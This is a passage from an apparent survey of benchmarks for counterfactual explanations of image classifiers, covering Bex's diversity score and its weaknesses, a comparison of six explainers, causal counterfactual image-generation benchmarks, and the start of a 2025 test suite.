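The dissertation describes the comparison inconsistently. In the text, a new change must be perpendicular or opposite to *all* the changes already kept, as in the rule above. The pseudocode accepts a change that is perpendicular to all of them or opposite to *any one* of them.

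The difference does not affect the five changes in the table, but it would affect a sixth change of (0, −1.6, 0), which repeats the third with a slightly larger step. Its cosine with the third is 1, so the rule in the text rejects it, but its cosine with the first is −1, which is enough for the pseudocode to accept it. The pseudocode would accept (0, −1.7, 0) for the same reason, and then (0, 1.8, 0), which is opposite to the third. Once the set contains two opposite changes, an explainer could add to its score indefinitely by repeating either of them, within the limit $r$.

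The rule in the text is the sensible one and fits the stated aim of removing repeats. If the software follows the pseudocode instead, the scores may include some of the redundancy that the procedure is supposed to remove. Kareem and colleagues warn that benchmarks often implement the same measure differently, which makes reliable comparison impossible. Anyone who reimplements Bex from the dissertation could run into this problem.

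Even under the stricter rule, an explainer can raise its count by adding irrelevant changes. For example, if a classifier's prediction flips whenever the font changes by +1, regardless of rotation, an explainer could return (0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, −1), which combine that font change with opposite rotations. Their dot product is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, so their cosine is 0 and Bex counts two explanations, although the font change caused both flips.

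If the explainer also returned the clearest explanation, (0, 1, 0), its score would fall from 2 to 1. Bex would keep that explanation first because it is the smallest change, then reject both tilted versions because each has a cosine of 0.71 with it.

More irrelevant attributes allow more copies of the same change. For example, with the attributes ordered as font, rotation, scale and horizontal position, the changes (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) are mutually perpendicular. Each contains the same font change, and together they would score 4 if $r$ were at least 4. A strict proximity limit therefore helps prevent gaming and keeps the images readable. None of the six explainers averaged more than 1.19 in the published comparison, so there is no sign that any of them exploited this weakness.

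This weakness exists because Bex checks only whether the whole change succeeds, not which parts were necessary. One possible fix is to undo each part in turn and see whether the flip remains. In the example with two tilts, this would remove the rotations and leave two identical font changes, and Bex would keep only one.

An explainer can also lose points without trying to game the score. Suppose changing the font alone, (0, 1, 0), or the rotation alone, (0, 0, 1), flips the classifier, and so does a smaller change to both, (0, 0.3, 0.3). Bex keeps the combined change first because it is the smallest. Its cosine with each of the others is 0.71, so Bex discards them, even though a person could interpret them most easily. Sorting by size therefore favors changes that resemble adversarial examples, which are usually small.

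The cut-offs also leave an odd gap between the two accepted ranges. With $\tau=0.1$, "nearly perpendicular" means an angle between about 84 and 96 degrees, and "nearly opposite" means more than about 154 degrees. Bex therefore rejects a change at 120 degrees to an earlier one as redundant, even though it is less similar to the earlier change than a perpendicular one would be.

### Are two fonts one explanation or two?

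Suppose switching to either of two thin fonts makes the classifier change its label. Whether Bex counts one explanation or two depends on how the attribute list represents fonts, which the dissertation does not specify. The dissertation shows the generator blending one font smoothly into another, but several representations would allow that.

If the list stores the font as a single number from 1 to 48, changes from font 20 to fonts 21 and 30 together count as one because they have the same direction, while changes from font 20 to fonts 19 and 21 count as two because their directions are opposite. The score would then depend on the arbitrary order in which the fonts are numbered. So would the proximity limit, since font 48 would be much farther from font 20 than font 21 is.

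Another common method, one-hot encoding, uses 48 numbers, of which the one for the current font is 1 and the rest are 0. Switching from font 20 to font 21 subtracts 1 in the twentieth place and adds 1 in the twenty-first. Switching to font 30 makes the same subtraction but adds 1 in the thirtieth place. The two changes share the subtraction, so their cosine is

$$\frac{(-1)(-1)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}}=0.5.$$

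With a tolerance of 0.1, Bex would treat the second switch as redundant. The same calculation applies to any two fonts, so complete font switches could add at most one point per image.

A network could also learn to represent each font by a short list of numbers, with similar fonts close together. Two thin fonts might then lie in almost the same direction from the original and count as one explanation, while a thin font and an ornate one might count as two. This would be closer to what a person means by a different explanation, but the score would depend on what the network had learned about similarity.

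Informed Search, which changes only the tied fonts, had average scores from 2.40 to 3.63 across the four scenarios. If the font were a single number and Bex followed the rule in the text, changing only the font could earn at most 2 points, one for each direction. So either Bex represents a font by several numbers, in which case the higher scores can reflect different fonts, or its software uses the looser rule in the pseudocode, in which case they may partly reflect copies.

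Velázquez Dorta lists the font as one of the seven attributes that describe an image. But when he varies the number of tied fonts, he calls them "spuriously correlated attributes", which seems to treat each font as a separate attribute. The better view depends on what the developer intends to do. A developer who plans to retrain the classifier on a balanced mixture of fonts only needs to know that the font matters, so one example may be enough. But deciding which documents the current classifier can read safely requires knowing every font that causes it to make errors.

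## Bex: what the comparison found

Velazquez and co-authors ran six explainers on all four Bex scenarios and compared them with Informed Search, the reference method, which is given the fonts that go with each label. Informed Search found an average of 2.40 to 3.63 distinct explanations per image, depending on the scenario. None of the six explainers averaged more than 1.19.

### How the explainers search

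Four of the six follow the classifier's gradient. Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) proposed the simplest, Latent-CF, as a baseline for judging more complicated explainers. It starts from the latent description of the original image and follows the gradient until the probability of the new label reaches a chosen value, such as 0.5. Its objective contains only the classifier's output, so it has no penalty for changing many attributes at once.

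DiCE, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan published in 2020, looks for several counterfactuals together. On Bex it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}\big(\hat h(z'),y'\big)+\lambda_1\,d(z,z')+\lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}.$$

The hinge loss falls to zero once the classifier prefers the new label $y'$ by a fixed margin. The distance $d$ keeps each counterfactual close to the original, and the diversity loss is small when the counterfactuals for an image are far apart. xGEM works in much the same way but has no diversity loss. DiVE uses a similar objective and also freezes the attributes with the highest Fisher information, to avoid trivial counterfactuals.

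Growing Spheres and StylEx do not use the gradient. After Growing Spheres finds a nearby point with a different label, it undoes the smallest changes so that only a few attributes differ. StylEx's search, AttFind, shifts one attribute at a time.

Informed Search changes only the tied fonts, so it cannot produce a trivial counterfactual or a causal flip, both of which require a new character. Its score is a useful reference, but an explainer could score higher by finding the same fonts and also a character that the classifier fails to recognise.

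### One explanation per image

The table gives the average number of distinct explanations per image over three runs:

| Explainer | 6 fonts, 50% correlation | 6 fonts, 95% | 10 fonts, 50% | 10 fonts, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed Search | 2.40 | 2.67 | 2.80 | 3.63 |
| DiCE | 1.18 | 1.17 | 1.13 | 1.19 |
| xGEM | 1.18 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| StylEx | 1.04 | 1.17 | 1.15 | 1.12 |
| DiVE | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
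| Growing Spheres | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Latent-CF | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The reported spread between runs is 0.20 to 0.40 for Informed Search and at most 0.02 for the explainers, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Most of the gap comes from the second explanation onward. In the scenario with 10 fonts and 95% correlation, Latent-CF found no explanation for 19% of the images if it never found more than one per image. If Informed Search found at least one for every image, those failures account for only 0.19 of the 2.82 points between the two methods. The rest comes from the further explanations that Latent-CF missed. DiCE did best of the six in this scenario, but if it found at least one explanation for every image, it found a second for at most 19% of them.

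The count is a little unfair to some of the explainers. Latent-CF looks for a single counterfactual and Growing Spheres looks for the nearest one, so neither is meant to return a varied set. DiCE has a diversity loss for that purpose, but it averages 1.17 over the four scenarios, and xGEM averages 1.16 without one. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since xGEM, unlike DiCE, also takes changes in the pixels into account, but it gives no sign that the diversity loss helped. A likely reason is that counterfactuals can be far apart just because they differ in attributes that the classifier ignores.

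### Trivial counterfactuals

Trivial counterfactuals were fairly rare for every explainer:

| Explainer | 6 fonts, 50% correlation | 6 fonts, 95% | 10 fonts, 50% | 10 fonts, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xGEM | 12.46% | 6.45% | 10.17% | 6.38% |
| DiCE | 9.37% | 6.78% | 8.62% | 6.70% |
| Growing Spheres | 4.49% | 2.34% | 4.91% | 1.95% |
| StylEx | 2.41% | 1.58% | 3.37% | 1.62% |
| DiVE | 2.51% | 1.68% | 2.28% | 1.44% |
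| Latent-CF | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Informed Search | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Velazquez and co-authors describe these figures as the percentage of trivial counterfactuals that each explainer found, but do not define the total. The total is most naturally read as all the counterfactuals that the explainer returned, including those that left both labels unchanged. Trivial counterfactuals would then make up a larger share of the flips. With 6 fonts and 50% correlation, DiCE flipped the classifier's prediction in 32.90% of its attempts, so 9.37% of all attempts would be 28% of its flips. The same calculation gives only 18% for xGEM, although xGEM has the higher figure in the table.

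For every explainer that produced trivial counterfactuals, the rate fell when the correlation rose from 50% to 95%. One would expect this if the classifier came to rely more on the font, because changing the character would then flip its prediction less often.

Latent-CF had no trivial counterfactuals, but it also had the lowest score in every scenario. A low trivial rate is little evidence of quality by itself, because an explainer that returned every image unchanged would also have a rate of zero. Latent-CF changes each attribute slightly, which is seldom enough to turn one character into another, and Velazquez and co-authors found that its counterfactuals resembled adversarial attacks. Hvilshøj and colleagues had already shown that common scores favor such changes, and the trivial rate has the same weakness. The main Bex score ranks Latent-CF last, but only because the method found nothing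 for some images, and each adversarial-looking success could still score as high as a clean change of font.

DiVE's masks are supposed to prevent trivial counterfactuals, and its rates are low. But StylEx, which changes one attribute at a time and has no such mechanism, did slightly better with 6 fonts and slightly worse with 10, so the masks gave DiVE no clear advantage.

### Why gradient searches change almost everything

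Velazquez and co-authors also measured how much each explainer changed each attribute. DiCE, xGEM and Latent-CF changed nearly all of them by similar amounts. Growing Spheres and StylEx changed only one or two, often including the character.

An invented example shows why the gradient has this effect. Suppose the score for the current label falls by 0.6 for each unit of change in the font, 0.3 for rotation and 0.2 for scale, and the label flips once the score has fallen by 1. A search along the gradient changes all three in proportion to their slopes and stops at (1.22, 0.61, 0.41). Changing only the font would take 1.67 units. The combined change is shorter in straight-line distance, at 1.43, but a person looking at the result cannot tell that the font change would have been enough. Bex's proximity limit adds up the absolute changes, which makes the font change smaller, at 1.67 against 2.24.

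A search that restarts from the same image follows the same gradients and usually moves in nearly the same direction, so Bex counts the new result as redundant. Velazquez and co-authors conclude that changing everything makes an explainer more likely to find one good explanation but prevents it from finding several.

The original tests of Latent-CF had already shown this tendency. Balasubramanian and colleagues tried it on loan applications with six entries each, five of them continuous, for 1,000 customers whom a classifier expected to default. Latent-CF changed all five continuous entries every time, as did the three explainers that followed the gradient in the entries themselves. For one applicant, it lowered the predicted chance of default from 94.6% to 48.5% with these changes:

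| Entry | Original | Latent-CF |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 589 | 656 |
| Loan amount | $22,000 | $12,600 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| Annual income | $51,000 | $52,300 |
| Interest rate | 9.2% | 11.3% |

Balasubramanian and colleagues say that the credit score has an overwhelming effect on the risk of default. The applicant could not learn this from the list, which also includes a higher interest rate for no obvious reason. Latent-CF looked much more selective on handwritten digits, where it changed 29.7% of the pixels, compared with 96.9% for a plain gradient search over pixels. An explainer can therefore leave most pixels unchanged and still change nearly every attribute.

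Lang had raised the same objection to earlier explainers for photographs, which change all the relevant attributes at once, so StylEx changes them separately. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* argues that widely dispersed changes prevent explicit conclusions and can lead to confirmation bias, and it proposes confining the changes to one region of the image. This could separate a collar from a lawn, but not a character from its font, because both occupy the same pixels.

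### DiVE and the font

DiVE follows the gradient too, but it changed almost nothing except the font, especially when the correlation was strong. Velazquez and co-authors take this as a sign that DiVE distinguishes the correlated attribute from the causal one.

However, the masks cannot detect causes. They freeze whatever affects the classifier most, so DiVE leaves the character unchanged only if the character affects the classifier more than the font does. That was probably true here, because 38 or 42 of the 48 fonts carry no information about the label, and the classifier had to rely on the character for images in those fonts.

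DiVE's score of about 1 also means that it found the right attribute but kept changing it in much the same way. Informed Search changes only the font, so its 3.63 explanations are all font changes. DiVE's single explanation shows that the font matters, but not which fonts cause errors.

### High success rates and redundant results

The next table shows three more measures, each as a range over the four scenarios. The success rate counts both non-causal and causal flips, and the last column gives the share of successes that were causal.

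| Explainer | Flip rate | Success rate | Causal flips among successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed Search | 35.3–77.0% | 51.3–67.5% | 0% |
| xGEM | 66.5–76.0% | 61.7–78.3% | 2.2–4.5% |
| DiVE | 22.4–36.6% | 54.6–67.5% | 2.3–6.8% |
| DiCE | 31.8–33.3% | 39.2–56.7% | 26.2–29.2% |
| Growing Spheres | 34.9–37.4% | 31.7–44.6% | 0% |
| StylEx | 23.0–24.8% | 23.1–25.8% | 17.0–21.6% |
| Latent-CF | 21.0–24.2% | 21.0–24.2% | 0% |

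xGEM had a higher success rate than Informed Search in every scenario, and a higher flip rate in three of the four. It still found less than half as many distinct explanations. In its best scenario, 78.33% of its counterfactuals succeeded. If it had returned ten for an image, about eight would have been successes, but its average score there was 1.15, so nearly seven of the eight would have repeated an earlier one. Informed Search repeated itself too. Ten of its counterfactuals in the same scenario would have included about six successes and 2.67 distinct explanations.

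On Bex, xGEM had a higher success rate than DiVE in all four scenarios. Rodriguez and co-authors had earlier found that DiVE produced far more non-trivial counterfactuals than their version of xGEM. The two studies used different images, latent spaces and rules, so the reversal has no single clear cause.

The flip rate and success rate columns are not fully consistent with each other. Informed Search never changes the true label, so every flip it makes should be a success, and it has no other way to succeed. Its two rates should therefore be equal, but they differ by 15 to 27 percentage points, depending on the scenario, so the two columns cannot describe the same set of counterfactuals. For DiCE, DiVE, Growing Spheres and xGEM, all 16 published success rates are multiples of 1/240 after rounding, which would fit 80 cases in each of three runs. A sample that small would also help explain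 why the success rate of Growing Spheres has a spread of up to 15.63 points between runs, while the spread of its flip rate never exceeds 1.22. Comparisons within a column are therefore safer than comparisons across columns, and small differences in success rate mean little.

Velazquez and co-authors recommend xGEM for getting as many flips or successes as possible, and StylEx or DiCE for causal flips. They advise caution in choosing an explainer by any one of these measures, because so many of the results are redundant.

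### Did the explainers find the planted correlation?

The classifiers learned to use the font. With 6 tied fonts, Informed Search flipped 40.55% of predictions when the correlation was 50% and 76.97% when it was 95%. It also found more distinct explanations at the higher correlation.

A stronger correlation hardly changed the scores of the gradient-based explainers, although Velazquez and co-authors had predicted an improvement. Latent-CF gained the most of these, rising from 0.82 to 0.93 with 6 fonts, but its score did not change with 10. A wider test varied the number of tied fonts from 4 to 10 and the correlation from 10% to 95%. Again, only Informed Search responded clearly.

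This result is worrying for the explainers, and perhaps for the score. At a correlation of 10%, the font barely predicts the label, so there is little of the planted fault to find. An explainer that scores about the same at 10% as at 95% may be finding something other than that fault.

Velazquez and co-authors suggest that the explainers exploit the classifier's failure to recognise certain characters, which produces causal flips. This could partly explain the flat scores of DiCE and StylEx, but Growing Spheres and Latent-CF had equally flat scores with no causal flips in the four main scenarios. Small irregularities in the classifier may also produce successes, particularly for Latent-CF.

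They also suggest that scores did not improve with 10 fonts instead of 6 because 10 fonts are harder to learn, so the classifier relies more on the character and explainers produce more trivial counterfactuals. The figures support the claim about the classifier, since Informed Search flipped fewer predictions with 10 fonts, as it should if the classifier relied less on the font. But the rate of trivial counterfactuals fell, rather than rose, in seven of the ten comparisons between 6 and 10 fonts for the five explainers that produced any.

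### Several counterfactuals are not several reasons

On Bex, ten successful counterfactuals for one image from any of the six explainers would usually have amounted to one distinct change. A developer who sees all ten flip the label may wrongly assume that the explanation is thorough. The flip rate doesn't show the repetition because it counts every repeat as another success. Researchers who report several counterfactuals per image should therefore also report how many differ in what they change. On real photographs, counting these requires a latent space whose numbers correspond to recognisable attributes.

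Repetition has some value. If a thin font flips the label at three rotations, the developer learns that the effect does not depend on a particular angle. But the three pictures are all evidence for the same reason, so an explainer would help its users by grouping them.

Roughly three-quarters of the counterfactuals from StylEx and Latent-CF were uninformative because they did not flip the prediction. Software can discard these automatically by running the classifier on them. Trivial counterfactuals are also uninformative, and detecting them takes an oracle or a person, but they were much less common on Bex. For these six explainers, finding a second explanation that differs from the first would improve the results more than removing the few remaining trivial ones.

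Velazquez and co-authors write that their results could indicate little improvement in recent years. This is fair if methods are judged by the number of distinct explanations they produce, since Growing Spheres (2018) scored about the same as DiVE (2021). But the count ignores how easy the explanations are to interpret, and a picture in which only the font has changed is much easier to interpret than one in which all seven attributes have shifted slightly.

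### How far the results reach

Bex has one causal attribute and one correlated attribute. A dog classifier might rely on collars, grass and lighting all at once, and finding all three is a different task from finding several fonts. Bex would test that task more directly if its designers also tied the background colour or the rotation to the label. A low score on Bex shows that an explainer found few distinct changes on simple images, but Informed Search's high score does not show that it could find several unrelated faults.

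The benchmark supplies both the images and the classifiers. Kareem and colleagues found in their own comparison that an explainer's performance can vary substantially with the classifier's architecture, so the small differences among the six explainers might not hold for a different classifier. Velazquez and co-authors acknowledge that their score also leaves out speed and fragility, and advise users to test explainers on real data too.

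None of the six explainers uses a diffusion model, so the results don't directly show how diffusion-based explainers perform. Bender and colleagues tested those separately in 2025. No later paper appears to have run newer explainers on Bex, although its code is public and new ones can be added.

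## A benchmark for images that follow a causal graph

Unlike the attributes in Bex, those of a real face often affect one another. If a bearded man had been a woman, he would probably have had no beard, but software that edits only the attribute "gender" may draw a woman with a beard. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) compares how well image generators show what a picture would have looked like if one attribute had been different, including any resulting changes to other attributes.

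### Infer, intervene, predict

One of their datasets is Morpho-MNIST, a version of the MNIST digits in which software controls the thickness and brightness of the strokes. Thickness affects brightness, which the researchers call intensity. In an invented version of this relationship, a digit with thickness $t$ has intensity

$$i = 100 + 20t + 10u,$$

where $u$ stands for everything else that affects the intensity. Suppose a digit has thickness 3 and intensity 170. What would it have looked like with thickness 5?

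The calculation has three steps, called abduction, action and prediction. Abduction infers the unobserved factor from the original digit. Here $u$ must be 1, so the digit is a little brighter than usual for its thickness. Action sets the thickness to 5, overriding its usual causes. Prediction recomputes everything that depends on thickness with the same $u$, which gives an intensity of 210, so the new digit has to be both thicker and brighter. Setting the intensity to 210 instead would leave the thickness at 3, because intensity does not affect thickness.

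The image has unobserved factors of its own, such as handwriting style. An encoder infers them from the original, and a decoder redraws the picture from them and the new attributes. Two of the three model families in the benchmark also carry over fine detail, pixel by pixel:

$$x^* = \mu^* + \sigma^*\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and spread that the decoder predicts for a pixel under the old attributes, and $\mu^*$ and $\sigma^*$ are its predictions under the new ones. The fraction measures how far the real pixel $x$ was from the prediction.

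All of this assumes that the experimenter knows the causal graph (the diagram of which attributes affect which), that no unmeasured factor affects two attributes at once, and that every equation can be inverted.

### Datasets and models

Melistas and colleagues used CelebA with two graphs. The simpler one contains smiling and eyeglasses, which they assume are unrelated. In the larger one, age and gender affect both beards and baldness. Their third dataset, ADNI, consists of brain scans from a study of Alzheimer's disease. Its graph has six attributes, three of which directly affect the image: brain volume, the volume of the fluid-filled ventricles, and the position of the slice. The test scans come from just 38 people.

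The models are a variational autoencoder (VAE), a hierarchical VAE (HVAE), which arranges its latent variables in many layers from coarse to fine, and a generative adversarial network (GAN). A separate invertible network handles each attribute. The VAE describes an image with 16 latent numbers, while the HVAE for faces has 24 layers of latent variables, so part of any advantage the HVAE has may come from its size rather than its type. The HVAE also generated faces without regard to the requested attributes until Melistas and colleagues fine-tuned it with classifiers that penalised images that didn't match them.

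### What the benchmark measures

Composition tests whether a model reproduces an image when nothing about it is changed. The experimenter infers the unobserved factors and then regenerates the image, either once or ten times in succession. The score is the distance between the result and the original, measured on pixels or with LPIPS.

Effectiveness tests whether the requested change appears. A separate network predicts each attribute from the new image, and the score measures how well the prediction matches the value the attribute should have. The score is the average error for continuous attributes and F1 for most others. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

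Realism is FID, here between the counterfactuals and all the images in the dataset.

Minimality uses a score called counterfactual latent divergence, or CLD. Let $D$ be the distance between the original and the counterfactual in the latent space of yet another autoencoder. Then

$$\text{CLD}=\log\big(w_1 e^{P(S_{x^*}\le D)}+w_2 e^{P(S_x\ge D)}\big).$$

The first probability is the share of real images with the new attribute value that are at least as close to the original as the counterfactual is. The second is the share of real images with the old value that are at least as far from the original as the counterfactual is. Both are small when the counterfactual is farther from the original than most images with the old value but closer than most images with the new value. Unlike LPIPS, this score penalises a model for leaving the image unchanged. With both weights at one half, an unchanged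 photograph would get 0.62, while the published averages lie between 0.27 and 0.38.

### The hierarchical model came first

The table shows a selection of the results, with the larger graph for faces:

| Dataset and score | Better if | VAE | HVAE | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, LPIPS after one redrawing | lower | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.049 |
| Digits, accuracy of the requested digit | higher | 77.5% | 97.2% | 45.1% |
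| Digits, FID | lower | 10.1 | 5.4 | 35.6 |
| Faces, LPIPS after one redrawing | lower | 0.282 | 0.122 | 0.276 |
| Faces, F1 for the requested age | higher | 0.350 | 0.654 | 0.413 |
| Faces, F1 for the requested gender | higher | 0.909 | 0.949 | 0.982 |
| Faces, FID | lower | 59.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
| Brain scans, LPIPS after one redrawing | lower | 0.306 | 0.101 | 0.268 |
| Brain scans, error in ventricle volume | lower | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
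| Brain scans, FID | lower | 278.2 | 74.7 | 113.7 |

The HVAE scored best on most metrics. The VAE preserved the structure of images but blurred them. The GAN produced sharp images but distorted brain anatomy or changed the person's face. The models' minimality scores were nearly equal for faces with the larger graph, at 0.299 for the VAE, 0.304 for the GAN and 0.305 for the HVAE.

The VAE and HVAE both have composition errors well above zero, even though the formula for carrying over pixel detail, taken literally, returns the original exactly when no attribute changes. The software presumably loses detail at some other step. Pixel distance was misleading again. With the simple face graph, the HVAE came last on pixel distance but was far ahead on LPIPS.

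Downstream effects distinguish this benchmark from ordinary image editing, and the evidence on them is mixed. After a change of thickness, the HVAE's average error in intensity was 1.99, lower than the 3.52 when intensity was changed directly, so it had learned how the two are linked. The results for baldness were much worse, with an F1 of about 0.02 for all three models after a change of age. Melistas and colleagues attribute the low baldness scores to the small number of bald people in the training data. The network used to detect baldness reached an F1 of only 0.721 on real photographs, so its errors may also have contributed.

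### Diffusion models since 2024

The benchmark's main comparison has no diffusion model because existing ones could not handle graphs with several attributes. Melistas and colleagues adapted one as a trial. On faces with the simple graph, its LPIPS was a respectable 0.081 after one redrawing but rose to 0.542 after ten. The HVAE produced unrealistic artefacts on faces at 256 × 256 pixels.

*Causal-Adapter* (2025) attaches a small trainable network to Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model whose parameters stay fixed. On faces, it cut the best LPIPS from 0.122 to 0.017 and the best FID from 27.9 to 8.2. On brain scans, it cut FID from 74.7 to 9.1. The gains in effectiveness were smaller. It scored higher than the HVAE for gender and beards but lower for age (0.585 against 0.654) and baldness (0.588 against 0.611). Its CLD on faces, 0.310, was the worst of the four models until an additional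 step confined the edits to the relevant part of the image. That step lowered effectiveness for all four attributes.

Another experiment in *Causal-Adapter* tested the assumption that the causal graph is known, using synthetic pictures of a pendulum, a light and the pendulum's shadow. One wrong link in the graph roughly doubled the error in the shadow's length after the light moved, from 0.051 to 0.104, while the error in the shadow's position stayed at 0.033. A wrong graph can go unnoticed unless the experimenter checks the attribute it affects. Unlike the pendulum's shadow, the attributes in CelebA have no known physical law to check against.

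Researchers have also begun to change the set of scores. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) compares two ways of steering the same trained diffusion model. It drops composition because redrawing an image without a change does not meaningfully distinguish the two. It instead reports reversibility, which measures how well a model recovers the original image after making a change and then undoing it. Melistas and colleagues had left reversibility out because some interventions cannot be undone. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) adds a score for preserving identity, the LPIPS distance between the image redrawn without a change and the counterfactual.

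### A good generator is not an explainer

None of these experiments tests a classifier. The networks that predict age or baldness are used only to score the generated images, and the benchmark assumes that their predictions are correct. A model could score perfectly by drawing exactly what a person would have looked like with a smile, but this would not show whether a smile classifier responds to the mouth or to a necktie. Melistas and colleagues say that their task differs from explaining a classifier in both objective and method.

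A generator of this kind could still help explain a classifier. The experimenter changes one attribute, passes the new image to the classifier and sees whether the prediction changes. But changing an attribute also changes its downstream effects, which can make the result hard to interpret. Suppose a gender classifier relies on beards. Changing a bearded man's gender removes the beard and alters the rest of the face, so a changed prediction does not show which of the two mattered. Removing only the beard would show whether the beard mattered, since the man's gender stays the same. To test the rest of the face, the experimenter would have to change the gender while keeping the beard.

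The generator must be able to draw a bearded woman, although the training photographs contain hardly any. In *Causal-Adapter*, a plain version of the model also gave women other masculine features when it added a beard. A gender classifier might then change its prediction because of those features rather than the beard. The full version largely avoided adding them, which matters more for explaining a classifier than a lower FID does.

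### Looking the counterfactual up

Parafita and Vitrià had already tried to explain a classifier this way in *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* (2019). They object that the search for an ordinary counterfactual explanation starts from the desired prediction and considers the attributes only afterwards, so an attribute may change merely because it tends to accompany the one that matters. They prefer to set an attribute first and then observe the classifier's output.

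The benchmark uses 3D Shapes, a collection of 480,000 synthetic images of an object in a room, because none of the image generators considered for it met the requirements. The collection contains every combination of six attributes: the colours of the floor, wall and object, the object's shape and size, and the camera angle. Counterfactual images can therefore be looked up instead of generated.

Parafita and Vitrià invented a causal graph for these attributes. A weighted coin toss determines the image's "type", which is the label, and the type affects other attributes, including the floor colour. The floor and wall colours, coded as numbers, determine the brightness. They kept only images of medium brightness, so images with a high number for the floor colour usually had a low number for the wall colour. As a result, the wall colour became correlated with the type, even though neither affects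 the other.

Their published example is an image of type 0 that the classifier labelled type 1. They set each attribute to each of its possible values in turn, sampled 100 sets of attributes that followed from each change, and averaged the classifier's scores. Only changing the floor colour corrected the prediction, so they conclude that the floor colour caused the error. The floor colour also affects brightness, but changing the brightness alone did not correct the prediction.

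This clearly explains one decision, but it does not show that the classifier is faulty. The type is not visible in the image and can only be inferred from the attributes. An image of type 0 can have a floor colour more common for type 1, and even the best possible classifier would then get it wrong. Bex avoids this ambiguity because the character determines the label.

Parafita and Vitrià also skip abduction. In the digit example, they would draw a new $u$ after changing the thickness, so an unusually bright digit might become unusually dim. They skip it because the random numbers in their model are only used for sampling, and different sampling rules would give different counterfactuals. Their method therefore averages over plausible pictures instead of predicting how this particular one would change.

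### Causal generators on digits

*Causal Generative Explainers Using Counterfactual Inference* (Taylor-Melanson, Sadeghi and Matwin, 2024) keeps the abduction step and uses a VAE and a GAN to explain a classifier of Morpho-MNIST digits. Its version of the dataset adds slant as an attribute.

One of their methods produces counterfactual explanations by blending digit labels in the generator's input. To turn a four into a nine, it raises the share of "nine" until the classifier's prediction changes. Another version follows the classifier's gradient. It had an IM1 of 0.65 with either generator, against 2.89 for the counterfactual explainer in OmnixAI, an open-source toolkit. It also had the highest rate of agreement with an oracle.

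These scores are less impressive than they look because the search changes only the digit. Its successful results are therefore trivial counterfactuals by design, which do well on both IM1 and the oracle score. The causal graph also contributes little, since thickness, intensity and slant all stay fixed during the search.

In their other experiments, Taylor-Melanson and colleagues estimated how much each attribute affected the classifier's output and found that slant and thickness mattered more than intensity. In one case, a strong slant nearly made the classifier label an eight as a five. They also looked for the smallest set of pixels that would keep a digit's label. Thicker digits needed fewer pixels, but the researchers suspect that intensity was responsible, because their generator brightens a digit whenever it thickens it. To separate the two effects, they would have had to change the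 thickness while keeping the intensity fixed.

### Tracing a change back to its causes

The three-step method overrides the cause of whatever it changes. Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, leave every causal law in place and ask which background conditions would have had to differ. If $u$ is the list of unobserved factors and $F$ turns them into attributes and an image, their basic method solves

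$$\arg\min_{u'}\;\sum_i w_i\lVert u'_i-u_i\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad F_S(u')=x^*_S.$$

The condition says that the chosen attributes $S$ must take their new values $x^*_S$. The weights $w_i$ are normally 1.

Raising the intensity of the earlier digit, which has thickness 3 and intensity 170, to 210 by intervention would leave the thickness at 3 and produce an unusually bright, thin digit. Backtracking instead changes both unobserved factors. If one unit of the factor behind thickness adds one unit of thickness, the smallest change raises the thickness to 4.6 and $u$ from 1 to 1.8, which gives an intensity of $100+92+18=210$. Both methods give the same answer when the target is a new thickness, since thickness has no cause in the graph.

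The special case involving only an image and a classifier's prediction is the familiar search through a generator's latent space for an image with another label. But Kladny and colleagues stress that a prediction differs from the attribute it predicts. Pneumonia changes an X-ray, and the X-ray determines the classifier's output. Their method mainly addresses questions about the attribute itself, such as how the X-ray would have looked without pneumonia.

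When Kladny and colleagues asked how an elderly woman in CelebA would have looked with a beard, their backtracking method changed her gender, kept her age and made her balder, as the graph requires for an old man. They consider it a weakness of interventions that they can produce pictures unlike the original data. That criticism is fair if the aim is to learn how the attributes are related. But the backtracking picture is of little use for testing whether a gender classifier relies on beards, because the beard and the gender changed together.

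## The 2025 test suite of Bender and co-authors

A causal image generator can score well without explaining any classifier. In a June 2025 paper, Bender and colleagues find a related problem with explainers, which researchers have tuned to produce realistic images with small changes. Neither property guarantees that a counterfactual shows what the classifier relies on. They propose tests for other properties and introduce a new explainer, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), which did best on most of the tests.

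### Fidelity, understandability and sufficiency

The requirements come from a 1993 text by Swartout and Moore on expert systems, programs that had to justify their conclusions to users. Bender and colleagues adapt three of its five requirements to counterfactuals and leave out the two about the resources needed to build and run an explainer.

Fidelity means that an explanation correctly describes what the model does. A counterfactual has fidelity if the change could plausibly occur in practice and the classifier responds to it strongly enough to flip its prediction. If the flip depends on a small local irregularity of the classifier, the counterfactual lacks fidelity, even if the image looks realistic.

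Understandability means that a person can grasp the explanation quickly. Bender and colleagues take this to mean changing only a few features, counted in a space whose dimensions people can interpret. Sufficiency means that the explanation contains enough information to act on, which they take to mean providing several different counterfactuals for each image. A classifier may have several faults, and a developer who sees only one will repair only that one.

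### What the experimenters know about each dataset

The suite tests classifiers for smiling and blond hair on ordinary CelebA photographs, which have no known correct counterfactuals to compare against. Bender and colleagues describe what changed in a face using another network that predicts the 40 CelebA attributes, so the description leaves out features that are not on that list.

In a second version of the smile data, Bender and co-authors paste a copyright tag into the bottom right corner of the photographs and make it correlate with smiling. They know exactly which pixels belong to the tag.

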